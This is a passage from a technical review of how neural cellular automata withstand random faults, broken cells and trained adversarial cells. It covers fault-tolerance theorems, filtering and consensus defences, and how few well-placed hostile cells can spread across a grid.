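| 100 pixels removed | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 500 pixels removed | 0.040 | 0.018 |

Neighbouring cells in the mixture often run different networks, and the picture usually recovers better as a result than it does with the single rule. A grid can evidently cope with several rules if they were trained together. Without the random input, however, the mixture did worse than the single rule on one emoji after noise (0.071 against 0.049 at the 10% level).

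Tolerance also varies between designs. The 2026 paper *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* describes an NCA that starts from a pre-pattern, a prepared arrangement of cell states. The researchers trained it with each cell having a 75% chance of updating, then lowered that chance to as little as 25%. Its error hardly rose, while a goal-guided NCA without a pre-pattern quickly diverged.

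In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained NCAs to solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Adding random noise to the cells' states at test time improved accuracy, probably because noise can dislodge a grid that has settled on a nearly correct solution. When they set circular patches of cells to zero in 201 × 201 mazes, the NCA repaired the path and finished the maze. It had trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, but its training included noise and damage.

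NCAs tolerate damage to information stored in their grid less well. The NCA in *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) adapts to a classification task by writing what it learns into a 28 × 28 grid. One circle of noise, covering 6.4% of the grid, lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 93.4%. A second circle lowered it to 81.8%, a drop more than twice as large.

None of these disturbances is designed to produce a particular wrong result. The digit attack often worked with 1% of the cells, far below the 10 to 25% of pixels that Milite and colleagues disturbed. The hosts and tasks differ too much to compare these percentages directly. Milite and colleagues also applied their noise only once, while the adversarial cells kept signalling.

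### What the theory of fault tolerance guarantees

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem since the 1970s. Each cell holds 0 or 1, all cells start with the same value, and the grid has to retain that value while random faults keep changing cells.

The best-known solution is Toom's rule, which Pippenger and McCann (2007) describe in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Suppose the grid should store 0 and a 5 × 5 block has flipped to 1. The cell in the block's north-east corner has 0 to the north and east, so it returns to 0. Its western and southern neighbours return to 0 in the next step, and the correction moves diagonally through the block. A k × k block disappears in 2k − 1 steps, so the 5 × 5 block takes 9 steps.

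The lopsided neighbourhood is essential. If each cell instead took a majority vote among itself and its four nearest neighbours, a 2 × 2 block of errors would last forever, because each cell in the block would see three wrong votes out of five.

Toom proved that his rule can hold a bit indefinitely on an infinite grid. Suppose each cell suffers a fault with probability ε at each step, independently of other cells and steps. For any error level δ above zero, there is an ε above zero that keeps the chance of a given cell being wrong at a given time at or below δ. This holds even if an adversary who knows where and when all faults will occur chooses what each faulty cell does, as long as the adversary can't choose the places and times.

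A single row of cells is much harder to protect. A long block of errors there has no corner to erode, and a cell near either end of the block has about as much evidence for one value as for the other. The positive rates conjecture held that every one-dimensional automaton eventually loses all information about its starting state if every local error has a positive probability. Péter Gács disproved it in 1986 and published an expanded version of the proof, *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, in 2001. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) explains that his automaton simulates itself at larger and larger scales. Rare random errors arrive in bursts that are mostly isolated from one another, and each scale corrects bursts too large for the one below.

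Any finite grid with such noise eventually loses its stored information, so what matters for real grids is how fast the memory time grows with grid size. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) call a rule a robust memory if this time grows without limit as the grid gets larger, and if small changes in the amount or direction of the noise don't change that. They trained small networks to erase large blocks of errors under noise, then converted each network into a rule with two states. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories. Most of the failures behaved like a symmetric majority vote, which leaves the 2 × 2 block in place.

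Their measurements also show that the direction of the noise matters. In their model, a faulty cell takes a random value. One lopsided voting rule, in which cells update at random times, keeps its memory up to a noise rate of about 26% when faults write 0 and 1 equally often (the figure for Toom's rule is about 14%). When every fault writes the same value, the limit drops to about 4%. Half of the unbiased faults write the correct value, so the fairer comparison is 13% against 4% of cells receiving a wrong value per update. Errors that all favour one value are therefore about three times as damaging to this rule.

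Pajouheshgar and colleagues also changed rules at random. A rule with two states and a 3 × 3 neighbourhood is a list of 512 outputs. For three of the rules, at least half of the altered versions could still erase blocks of errors until the number of random changes reached 50 or more. Every cell ran the altered rule, so the result doesn't show what a few mutated cells would do among normal ones, but it is some evidence that small random changes to a rule are not usually disastrous.

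### Permanently broken cells

A permanently broken cell violates the assumption that faults are independent from one step to the next. If a cell errs independently with probability p at each step, the chance that it errs on t successive steps is pᵗ, which is one in ten billion for p = 0.01 and t = 5. If instead 1% of cells are permanently broken, the chance that a given cell is wrong on five successive steps is one in a hundred, and the same is true for five thousand steps. Error-correcting rules rely on errors being temporary, so they can't correct a permanently broken cell.

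Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Suppose the grid stores 0 and one cell is stuck at 1. The cell to its west stays at 0 because its own value and its northern neighbour's are still correct. But once a random fault sets that cell to 1, two of the three values are wrong and it stays at 1. The next cell to the west is now in the same position, and so are cells to the south. Any cell whose northern and eastern neighbours are both wrong turns wrong without a fault of its own. If random faults only write 1, nothing reverses this, and the error eventually fills the whole quarter of the grid to the south-west. With a fault rate of one in a thousand, the error moves west along the stuck cell's row by about one cell per thousand steps.

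Pippenger and McCann report, from McCann's doctoral thesis *Memory in Media with Manufacturing Faults* (2007), that Toom's rule and every other monotone two-state rule on the flat square grid fail when random and permanent faults are combined, however low the fault rates. A rule is monotone if changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0, as in any majority vote. A three-dimensional version of Toom's rule does tolerate both kinds of fault together.

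Under a monotone rule, an adversary does the most harm by always writing the wrong value, so a cell stuck at that value does as much harm as any adversary in the same position. An NCA's network need not be monotone, and its cells exchange many numbers instead of one vote. An attacker may therefore find signals that do more harm than a stuck value, as the trained digit cells presumably did.

More neighbours can make up for broken cells. McCann and Pippenger (2012), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*, studied majority voting on curved surfaces where more than four squares can meet at a point. With five or six squares at each point, the grid tolerates random faults but not permanent ones, while seven or more let it tolerate both. The failures come from a "pier-supported bridge", a chain of wrong cells between permanently broken ones. Each cell in the chain gets enough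 wrong votes from the others to stay wrong, so the error persists if they all fail at once.

At very high fault rates the price becomes steep. In their 2007 paper, Pippenger and McCann analyse a network shaped like a tree, in which each cell takes a majority vote of d cells below it. They prove that a fault rate of ½ − ξ is tolerable, even with permanent faults under an adversary's control, if

d ≥ (2/ξ²) ln(2/ξ)

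For a fault rate of 40%, ξ is 0.1 and d is about 600, whereas an NCA cell usually has eight neighbours. Even with d that large, the guarantee is only that each cell is wrong at most 45% of the time.

### Disabled bricks

Experiments with disabled cells look much more encouraging than these theorems. Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, built an NCA out of physical cubes. Each cube exchanges messages through its six faces to identify which of seven kinds of object it belongs to, such as a plane, guitar or boat. With all cubes working, every cube in the four shapes they built classified its shape correctly in three runs per shape.

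They then disabled 5, 10 or 15% of the cubes at random, which stopped those cubes from sending or receiving messages, and ran five trials for each shape at each percentage. Most shapes did well at 5%, and the plane and the boat lost little accuracy even at 15%. The guitar was fragile because a single failed cube in its neck can cut the body off from the head.

The share of broken cells is a poor guide to the damage when a shape has a bottleneck. The guitar had only 26 cubes, so 5% is about one cube and 15% is about four. If its neck were a line of five cubes (an invented number), one random failure would have a 19% chance of cutting it, and four would have a 60% chance.

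*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a similar test on an automaton whose rule is a learned circuit of logic gates. The researchers permanently disabled a large portion of its cells while it generated a pattern. The damage stayed contained, and performance declined gradually instead of collapsing.

These results don't contradict McCann's theorem, because disabled cells are a much weaker threat than cells stuck at the wrong answer. When a cube receives no message through a face, it fills in the same default values as when nothing is attached there. A dead cube therefore looks like a hole, and the others only have to recognise a plane with some pieces missing. The cubes can also keep consulting the shape, much as digit cells keep reading their pixels, while the automata in the theorem have only their memory. Moreno and colleagues did not try the harsher test of programming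 some cubes to keep sending the messages of a cube that classifies itself with high confidence as part of a boat.

### Sound cells that their neighbours misread

In Singh's experiment, every cell works and runs the same rule, but two groups of cells use different signal codes. The 50 cells form a ring and have to agree on whether they started with more ones or more zeros. Between 35 and 65% of the cells start as ones, and Singh excludes near-ties. Each cell holds a vote and seven hidden numbers, and reads only its two nearest neighbours. The rule was trained on this task in a ring where all cells used the same code.

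For the test, a block of cells making up 30% of the ring becomes a minority with its own code. When a cell reads the hidden numbers of a neighbour from the other group, they first pass through the matrix

T(d) = (1 − d)I + dM

I is the identity matrix, and M shuffles the hidden numbers into a fixed random order. The distance d ranges from 0 (a shared code) to 1 (a complete shuffle). A cell also reads the other group's votes with the sign reversed, so a vote for one counts as a vote for zero. Without this reversal, cells could copy votes across the border and largely ignore the hidden signals.

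Suppose M swaps two channels that hold 1 and 0. At d = 0.5 the reader receives 0.5 and 0.5, so the difference between the channels is lost. At d = 1 the reader receives 0 and 1, so all the information is still there, but in the wrong channels.

Singh ran 4,800 trials for each value of d, using five separately trained models. Agreement took longer as d rose from 0 to 1, and the delay grew faster at larger distances. Accuracy held up fairly well at first and then declined. Results were worst at d = 1, where signals arrive at full strength with the wrong meaning, rather than near d = 0.5, where mixing weakens signals most and so loses the most information. Signals with the wrong meaning therefore seem to do more harm than weak ones.

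In the example runs that Singh shows, disagreement collects at the border between the groups, partly because their votes are reversed. Even after both groups agree on the right answer, each border cell reads a vote for the wrong one from across the border at every step. In this respect the border acts like a permanent fault, although no cell is broken. On a two-dimensional grid, a pocket of disagreement likewise persists at the minority's block. The two groups' final votes differ only slightly, and the groups don't settle on opposite answers.

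Singh also varied the minority's share at d = 0.8 and found no clear effect on speed or accuracy. The ring helps explain this, because a single block has two ends whatever its length, so only four cells ever misread a neighbour. If the same 30% were scattered at random, there would be about 21 borders (50 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7) instead of two. The finding is therefore little evidence of how many misread cells a group can tolerate. On a grid, a larger block has a longer border, but Singh doesn't include minority size among the findings reported to carry over to the grid.

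Singh tested rings of 20 to 120 cells, and the second code caused longer delays in larger rings. This is the most worrying result for large groups, but some of it could come from how Singh measures time. A run counts as agreed when 95% of cells share a vote, and a run that never reaches that threshold counts as lasting its full length. If larger rings had longer runs, the same share of failed runs would add a larger delay. The models had also trained only on rings of 50 cells. Reporting the share of failed runs separately for each ring size would show how much of the trend remains without them.

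Misreading mostly slowed this group down, and a rule trained on mixed codes largely avoided even the loss of accuracy. In the digit experiment, by contrast, trained cells moved whole digits to a chosen false answer. The difference may be partly because a reversed vote opposes whatever the neighbour holds, so its errors don't consistently favour ones or zeros, while every adversarial digit cell pushes towards eight. A convenient way to measure what training adds would be to replace the four border cells in Singh's ring with cells trained to make the ring answer "one", and compare the result with the misread border.

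## Defences: identity marks, varied training and filtering of neighbours

Nobody seems to have tested a defence for NCAs against a trained attacker. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* took some of its inspiration from generative adversarial networks, where researchers usually train two competing networks together. But in both sets of attack experiments the host was frozen, so it could not adapt. No later work appears to have trained a host against hostile cells, so the results so far all describe hosts that had never encountered them.

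Joint training on digits could work in alternating rounds. In one round, the program would adjust the adversarial weights to make more cells answer "eight". In the next, it would adjust the host's weights to make host cells answer correctly with the adversarial cells present. A fair test would then freeze the new host and train a fresh attacker against it from random weights, because the host might have learned to resist only the attackers used in training. Adversarial training did not make image classifiers harder to reprogram, which is discouraging, but that training used altered pictures rather than reprogramming attacks.

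Existing robustness tests are milder. Spitznagel and Keuper, for example, remove cells or randomly alter the conditions given to the NCA. *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) twice overwrote a patch covering a quarter of the grid with random values. Its NCA uses attention, which sets how much weight a cell gives each neighbour. It stayed stable without training on such noise, while a comparison design diverged. Attention might also help a cell ignore an adversarial neighbour. However, a trained attacker, unlike random noise, could learn to produce states that attract weight.

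*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* describes a more general difficulty, which is that when cells join into a larger body, their signals merge and information about where each one came from is lost. A good design would have to balance checking messages against letting cells merge flexibly.

### An identity channel

When two ordinary organisms grow close together, tumour-like growths often sprout from them and start to form new organisms. Stovold gave each cell an identity value to keep neighbouring organisms intact, not to resist an attack. This value could preserve some information about the source of a signal.

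Stovold added a 17th channel to the Growing NCA's 16 and trained three models to grow the same gecko. Model A was the control, with no constraint on the extra channel. Model B had to keep the channel at 1.0 in every living cell. Model C had to copy its seed's value for the channel to every living cell, and was trained with seed values of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Stovold trained every organism alone on an empty grid.

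For the test, Stovold grew two organisms of the same model side by side for 1,000 steps. Five horizontal distances, 16 pairs of vertical positions and seven delays between the seeds gave 560 pairs per model, or 1,680 in total. Stovold measured how far each result was from a picture of two intact geckos in their expected places. The range of errors was much wider for model A than for the other two at every distance except the largest, where the organisms hardly interacted.

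The table gives Stovold's significance tests for the three smallest distances. With three comparisons at each distance, a p-value must be below about 0.017 to count as significant. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one model has a larger error than a randomly chosen run of the other, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Distance between seeds | A against B | A against C | B against C |
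|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | p = 0.00002, effect 0.67 | p = 0.0001, effect 0.65 | Not significant |
| 9 | p = 0.0000005, effect 0.69 | p = 0.0099, effect 0.60 | p = 0.002, effect 0.62 |
| 6 | Not significant | p = 0.00003, effect 0.66 | Not significant |

These effects are small to medium, and the tiny p-values probably make them look more certain than they are. Each distance has 112 runs per model, but only the difference between the two vertical positions matters, which leaves 49 distinct arrangements. Stovold also appears to have trained each model only once. Zuo and colleagues found that retraining the same NCA can produce a much more or less stable rule, so some of the difference between A and B could be luck. Repeating the test with ten separately trained copies of each model would settle this.

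Most surprisingly, the extra channel helps even when both organisms share one value. Every living cell in a model B pair holds 1.0, so the channel can't help a cell tell its own body from the other. Dead cells hold zeros, so the channel nearly duplicates opacity. The improvement may therefore come from the extra constraint on the cells' updates and have little to do with identity. A control model trained to copy its opacity into the extra channel would test this.

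Model C had larger errors than model B at distance 9 partly because its organisms moved apart, away from their expected places. In one example, the second gecko moved after the two had interacted for about 350 steps, although training had included neither movement nor neighbours. Stovold then tried all nine combinations of seed values in one arrangement. One gecko moved away in seven of them, including all three in which both geckos had the same value. In the other two, the gecko seeded with 0 broke up, which organisms with that value often did anyway. This test therefore gives no evidence that cells respond to a difference between a neighbour's value and their own.

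### Why an attacker could copy the mark

The two organisms in each of Stovold's pairs ran the same rule, and neither was trained to mislead the other. Every cell can also write its own identity value, so an adversarial cell in a model B gecko could keep its value at 1.0. Gradient descent would find this quickly if it made the attack work better.

A mark would be harder to forge if cells could read it but not change it. Cells in the Digit NCA can read but not change their pixel's brightness, though this describes the drawing, not the cell's rule. The takeover model's two opacities contain suitable information, but its cells read only their sum. Cavuoti and colleagues chose this partly to encourage cells to use the hidden channels to tell the types apart. One could give the host both opacities separately, train it with invaders present, and test whether a new invader still takes over. Giving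 both opacities to the frozen host would not help, because it has no trained weights for the second one.

Even an unforgeable identity mark would work only if the few host cells next to an attacker used it to reject the attacker's signal. In the digit attack with 1% adversarial cells, most host cells received the false signal from other host cells, whose marks would be genuine. Cells further along the stroke would therefore have no way to identify the signal as false.

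### Training on mixed signal codes

Varied training is another possible defence. Singh tested a ring of cells in which a minority used a different signal code, and also trained a model on mixed codes. For each training batch, Singh drew the distance d between the codes at random from 0 to 1 and the minority share from 0 to 50%. This model was more accurate overall than the one trained on a single code, and its accuracy barely changed as d increased, though Singh describes the gap between the models as modest.

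The test of the second model is too limited to support Singh's conclusion that the model is robust to mismatch absent from its training. Training covered the full range of distances and included minority shares around the 30% used in testing. Training and testing also used the same matrix M, which shuffles the seven hidden numbers into one fixed order out of 5,040 possible orders.

A rule could work under one shuffle and fail under another. Suppose M swaps channels p and q, and a cell holds p = 1 and q = 0. A reader from the other group receives 1 − d and d. Both values depend on the distance d, but their sum is always 1. A rule that puts its message in p + q can therefore transmit it equally well at every distance, which would keep accuracy flat. If a different shuffle moved q's value to a third channel, the message would no longer arrive intact.

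The sum of all seven channels survives every shuffle, so a rule that uses only this sum would handle any new code. Training with a single M does not particularly favour that solution, which would reduce seven numbers to one. Singh includes a plot covering five permutations and three random runs, but cites it to support the claim that mismatch hurts performance, and doesn't say that a model trained with one permutation was tested on another. Supporting the stronger claim would require training on some permutations and measuring accuracy on the rest.

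Success on new permutations would still not make cells resistant to deception. Training on mixed codes prepares them for accurate messages that arrive scrambled, but an attacker sends readable messages that are false. For example, if host cells communicate through p + q, an adversarial cell can write a false value of p + q.

Varied training might even make a host weaker, as *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* suggested may happen with hosts that learn many patterns. The effect probably depends on what varies. In Singh's training, the signals varied while the right answer for a given ring stayed the same, so the model could learn to ignore differences in the signals. Training on digit swaps changed the right answer itself, so cells had to change their answers in response to signals. A sensible defence would be to keep the target fixed and expose the host to many kinds of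 false signal.

### Competing rules that all keep learning

*Petri Dish NCA* (Zhang, Risi and Darlow, ALIFE 2025) removed the restriction that only one side learns. It placed up to 15 NCAs, each with its own weights, on a 256 × 256 grid and trained each one throughout the simulation to increase its territory. This is the closest existing experiment to a host that adapts during an attack, although none of the NCAs has a pattern to protect.

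Part of each cell's state consists of attack channels and defence channels. When several rules propose an update to the same cell, the program scores each rule by how closely its attack numbers match the opponents' defence numbers, plus a fixed background. Suppose two rules compete, and A's attack has a similarity of 0.9 to B's defence and 0.1 to the background, while both similarities for B are 0.1. A's strength is then 1.0 and B's is 0.2. A function called softmax converts these into shares:

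A's share = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.2) ≈ 69%

B gets the other 31%, ignoring the background's share. The follow-up *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) points out that the winner doesn't take the whole cell, because the cell's new state is a weighted blend of the proposals. These shares also become the rules' new claims to the cell, and any claim below a threshold passes to the remaining rules.

A rule needs defence numbers that match its opponents' attacks as little as possible. No defence works against every opponent, because if two opponents have exactly opposite attacks, a defence with a similarity of −1 to one has a similarity of +1 to the other. Opponents can also change their attacks as they learn. This may be one reason territories grow and shrink in the simulations instead of settling.

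Sakana AI, the company behind the work, says the simulations show "territorial defense" and "spontaneous cooperation". The paper's evidence is preliminary: selected frames, videos and a plot in which the territories of two groups of rules grow and shrink. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cites the paper as a demonstration that ecological dynamics can emerge among rules trained by gradient descent. That is a reasonable reading, but it concerns the whole population and isn't evidence of how well any one rule can defend itself.

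One could measure defence by letting a rule compete until it holds a stable territory, then running two copies of the simulation, one with the rule's weights frozen and one where it keeps learning. The opponents would keep learning in both. The difference in lost territory would show how much continued learning protects the rule. For a lizard host, the loss would also have to include the error in its picture, since a rule rewarded only for territory could hold every cell and no longer form the lizard.

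This kind of learning also depends on a calculation made outside the cells, in which Zhang and colleagues add up each rule's territory over the whole grid and use the total to adjust the weights that all cells of that rule share. A host that defended itself this way would no longer rely only on signals between neighbours.

### Ignoring the most extreme neighbours

One defence comes from the theory of agreement among unreliable agents and needs no information from outside the neighbourhood. Each agent holds one number and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers, after discarding the most extreme values it receives. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues designed this method, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, for the worst case, in which the compromised agents know the whole network.

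*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact steps. An agent drops the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It likewise drops the F lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose an agent holds 0.5 and its eight neighbours hold 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 9 and 9. The plain average of all nine values is 2.39. With F = 2, the agent drops both nines, as well as 0.4 and 0.45, and averages the rest to get 0.53. The method works without identifying the adversarial neighbours, but it also discards two honest values. Toom's majority vote among three cells is related to this method, since the majority is the value left after removing the highest and the lowest.

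The method works only if enough information can pass between parts of the network. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. If no honest agent has more than F lying neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest agents always converge on one value. This requirement cannot be weakened in general, because some 2F-robust networks fail to reach agreement, as *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) notes.

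A network can have many connections and still fail to reach agreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network split into two halves, where every agent is connected to everyone in its own half and to one agent in the other. With 100 agents, each has 50 neighbours. If one half holds the value a, the other holds b, and F is 1, every agent discards the only value it receives from the other half. No agent ever changes its value, even though none of them sends false values.

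### The cost of filtering on a grid

The same thing can happen on an NCA grid. Nobody has tried this filter as an NCA defence, so the example below is hypothetical and gives each cell a single number.

Suppose the cells in the left half hold 0 and those in the right half hold 1. A cell just left of the border has eight neighbours, three of them across it. With F = 3, the cell drops all three ones and stays at 0, and the cells just right of the border likewise drop the zeros. The filter protects the cell if those three neighbours are sending false values, but it also stops correct information, such as a change to the digit further up the stroke, from ever crossing the border.

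Smaller values of F let some of it through. The table shows the cell's value after one step and the share of host cells inside a stroke that have more than F adversarial neighbours when an attacker scatters the adversarial cells at random.

| F | Value after one step, starting from 0 | More than F adversarial neighbours, 10% share | More than F adversarial neighbours, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
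| 0 | 0.33 | 57% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

F = 2 looks like a good compromise when attackers are scattered. They usually touch a cell alone or in pairs, while a true signal arriving along a straight front reaches it through three neighbours at once. But if three adversarial cells sit in a row, the cell facing the middle one accepts part of their false signal, which may then spread as a front of its own. An invading patch has such a row once it is three cells wide.

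The theorem also doesn't cover F = 2 here. If a straight border splits the grid in half, no cell has more than three neighbours across it, so the grid is at most 3-robust. Setting 2F + 1 equal to 3 gives F = 1. Bhandari and Vaidya's *On Reliable Broadcast in a Radio Network* gives a similar limit for broadcasting a message across a grid. With square neighbourhoods of radius r, each neighbourhood must contain fewer than r(2r + 1)/2 lying nodes. An NCA has r = 1, which makes the limit 1.5, so a cell can have at most one lying neighbour.

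Digits are harder to protect than an open grid because their strokes are narrow. In a stroke two cells wide, each cell receives information from further along the stroke through only two neighbours, so F = 2 blocks it. F = 1 is enough to block it in a stroke one cell wide.

No other local rule can fully avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that holds whatever method the agents use. If removing 2F agents can split a network, some set of F coordinated liars can prevent agreement on certain functions of the starting values. Where a digit's stroke is two cells wide, removing those two cells splits the digit, so a single liar there can be enough. The cells beyond that point receive one true report and one false one, and have no way to distinguish them. The digit host may often do better in practice, because the part of the drawing on those cells' own side is also evidence of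 which digit it is.

Longer-range communication would help. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that the network needs fewer connections if agents also receive values relayed from beyond their immediate neighbours. On an open grid, a cell at a straight border has three cells on the other side within a distance of one, and ten within a distance of two. An ordinary NCA can't use this method as it stands, because each cell blends its neighbours' values into its own state instead of forwarding them. This is the loss of source information that *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* described. Forwarding would need separate channels for each relayed value, and an adversarial cell could alter the values that pass through it.

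NCA cells exchange lists of numbers, and *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) treats agreement on such lists as a separate problem. Filtering each channel separately can produce odd states even when every cell is honest. Suppose a cell holds (1, 0, 0) and its two neighbours hold (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With F = 1, the cell keeps one of the neighbours' two 0s in the first channel and drops the neighbour's 1 in each of the other channels, which gives (0.5, 0, 0). Each original list adds up to 1, but the result adds up to 0.5, so it isn't a weighted average of them. A frozen host might never have encountered such a state in training, so its designers would have to train it with the filter in place.

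An attacker can adapt to the filter too, by sending values that aren't extreme. The theorem guarantees only that honest agents end up agreeing on something between their lowest and highest starting values. If those are 0.3 and 0.7, the theorem allows them to agree on 0.69, even if the correct average was 0.4. If a digit's cells start out divided between "three" and "eight", a guarantee of this kind would still allow the attacker to choose "eight".

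## How many hostile cells are needed and where they must sit

A designer choosing F for such a filter has to guess how many hostile neighbours a cell might have, and the attack experiments don't give a single number. The first three rows of the table below come from *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* and the others from Cavuoti and colleagues.

| Host and goal | Adversarial cells | Can they spread? | Does the effect outlast their removal? | Not measured |
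|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: every cell answers "eight" | 10% in training, often 1% in tests | No | Not in most digits | Success rate |
| Lizard: no tail | 10%, none in the tail | No | Not tested | Success rate, effect of position |
| Lizard: red | 60% (10% fails, 20–30% is unstable) | No | Not tested | Share of host cells that turn red |
| Lasting lizard: red | 2 × 2 square | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Success rate |
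| Lasting lizard: no tail | 2 × 2 square, also one cell | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Success rate, effect of position |
| Lasting bug: butterfly | 2 × 2 square, also 1% scattered | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Success rate, effect of position |
| Decaying lizard: preserve it | 3 × 3 square, also 1% scattered | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Whether untrained invaders would do |
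| Decaying butterfly: preserve it | 3% scattered, also 1% | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Whether untrained invaders would do |
| Decaying firework: preserve it | About 50% scattered | Yes | No host cells left to recover | Whether fewer would do |

The number of adversarial cells needed depends on the target, the time available and probably the host's task. It also depends heavily on whether the adversarial cells can multiply. Turning a lizard red required 60% of the cells to be adversarial when those cells couldn't spread, but four cells were enough when they could.

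The percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 60% share stays constant throughout the run, whereas the butterfly's 3% is a starting share that grows to 100%. Nobody searched systematically for the smallest share that works, so a lower number in the table doesn't necessarily mean a weaker host.

### Choosing which members to convert

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* compares the attacks to influence maximisation, the problem of choosing which members of a network to convert so that the change spreads as far as possible. The standard treatment is Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos's *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). Their motivating example was a company that gives away a few samples of a product and hopes the recipients will persuade their friends.

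In their linear threshold model, each member v gives every neighbour w a weight b(v, w), and v's weights add up to at most 1. Each member also draws a threshold θ(v) at random between 0 and 1. Member v converts as soon as

Σ b(v, w) ≥ θ(v)

where the sum runs over the neighbours that have already converted. Nobody converts back. If a cell gives each of its eight neighbours a weight of 1/8 and three have converted, the sum is 0.375, so there is a 37.5% chance that the cell's threshold is low enough for it to convert too. The problem is to pick the k starting members that give the largest expected number of converts at the end.

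Finding the best set is NP-hard, so a fast method that works on every network would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Kempe and colleagues prove this using vertex covers, which are sets of members that include at least one end of every link. Suppose each member's weights add up to exactly 1. If the attacker converts a vertex cover, every other member has only converted neighbours, so its weights from them add up to 1 and it converts. If the starting set misses both ends of some link, those two members may both draw thresholds too high to reach without each other. Finding k members that are certain to convert everyone therefore means finding a vertex cover of size k, which is known to be NP-hard.

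A simple greedy method still does well. It starts with nobody and repeatedly adds the member that raises the expected total most. The influence in this model has diminishing returns: adding a member to a small starting set gains at least as much as adding the same member to a larger set that contains the small one. Suppose the best k members would convert M in total and the greedy set so far converts g. Adding all k of the best members would close the gap of M − g, so at least one of them must close 1/k of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices the remaining gap is at most

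(1 − 1/k)ᵏ M ≤ M/e ≈ 0.37M

so the greedy set achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. In practice the program has to estimate each total by simulation, which lowers the guarantee very slightly.

Kempe and colleagues tested the method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. It did about 18% better than picking the physicists with the most links and over 40% better than picking the most central ones. Physicists chosen in either of these ways are often close to one another, so converting all of them is partly wasteful.

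### A threshold rule on a grid

The 63% guarantee depends on the thresholds being random. If every cell has the same fixed threshold, clustering the hostile cells can be essential instead of wasteful. *Nucleation Parameters for Discrete Threshold Growth on Z2* (Gravner and Griffeath, 1997) studies rules in which a cell flips once θ of its eight neighbours have flipped, and never flips back.

Each cell along the sides of a 2 × 2 square of flipped cells touches two of them, and each cell diagonally outside a corner touches one. At θ = 2, the eight cells along the sides flip in the first step, and the corner cells and some cells further out flip in the second. At θ = 3, no other cells flip.

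A 3 × 3 square spreads at θ = 3. The cell just outside the middle of each side touches three flipped cells, so four cells flip in the first step. Each of these gives the two cells beside it along that side a third flipped neighbour, and they flip in the second step. The corners flip in the third step, completing a 5 × 5 square, and the spread continues.

No solid square spreads at θ = 4, however large, because a cell outside a straight side touches at most three cells of the square. According to Gravner and Griffeath, when each cell reads ρ cells in every direction, a finite patch can grow forever only if θ is at most ρ(2ρ + 1). This limit is 3 for an ordinary NCA neighbourhood, so no other finite shape can grow forever at θ = 4 either. They also cite a theorem by Bohman that a finite patch which keeps growing under such a rule eventually covers the whole grid.

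The next table applies the rule to a 90 × 90 grid whose opposite edges join, so every cell has eight neighbours.

| Cells flipped at the start | Share of grid | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 0.04% | Fills the grid | Fills the grid | Stalls |
| 2 × 2 square | 0.05% | Fills the grid | Stalls | Stalls |
| 3 × 3 square | 0.1% | Fills the grid | Fills the grid | Stalls |
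| One full row and one full column | 2.2% | Fills the grid | Fills the grid | Fills the grid |
| 900 cells, evenly spaced three apart | 11% | Stalls | Stalls | Stalls |
| 45 × 45 square | 25% | Fills the grid | Fills the grid | Stalls |

At θ = 3, three cells in a row fill the grid, but four in a square flip no others. The row spreads because the cells above and below its centre each touch all three, and after two steps it becomes a 3 × 3 square. The 900 spaced cells don't spread even at θ = 2, because each remaining cell touches exactly one of them. At θ = 4, a full row and a full column together fill the grid, with less than a tenth as many cells as the large square contains. They form four inner corners, where an unflipped cell touches five flipped ones, and they have no ends because they wrap around the grid.

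At θ = 3, three well-placed cells are enough to fill the grid, but cells scattered at random may not spread at all. If each cell starts flipped with a probability of 1%, fewer than one cell on average has three flipped neighbours, and in more than half of all placements nothing further flips. At 10%, nearly 300 cells flip in the first step and the grid is practically certain to fill. A critical share between 1 and 10% would therefore apply only to random placement.

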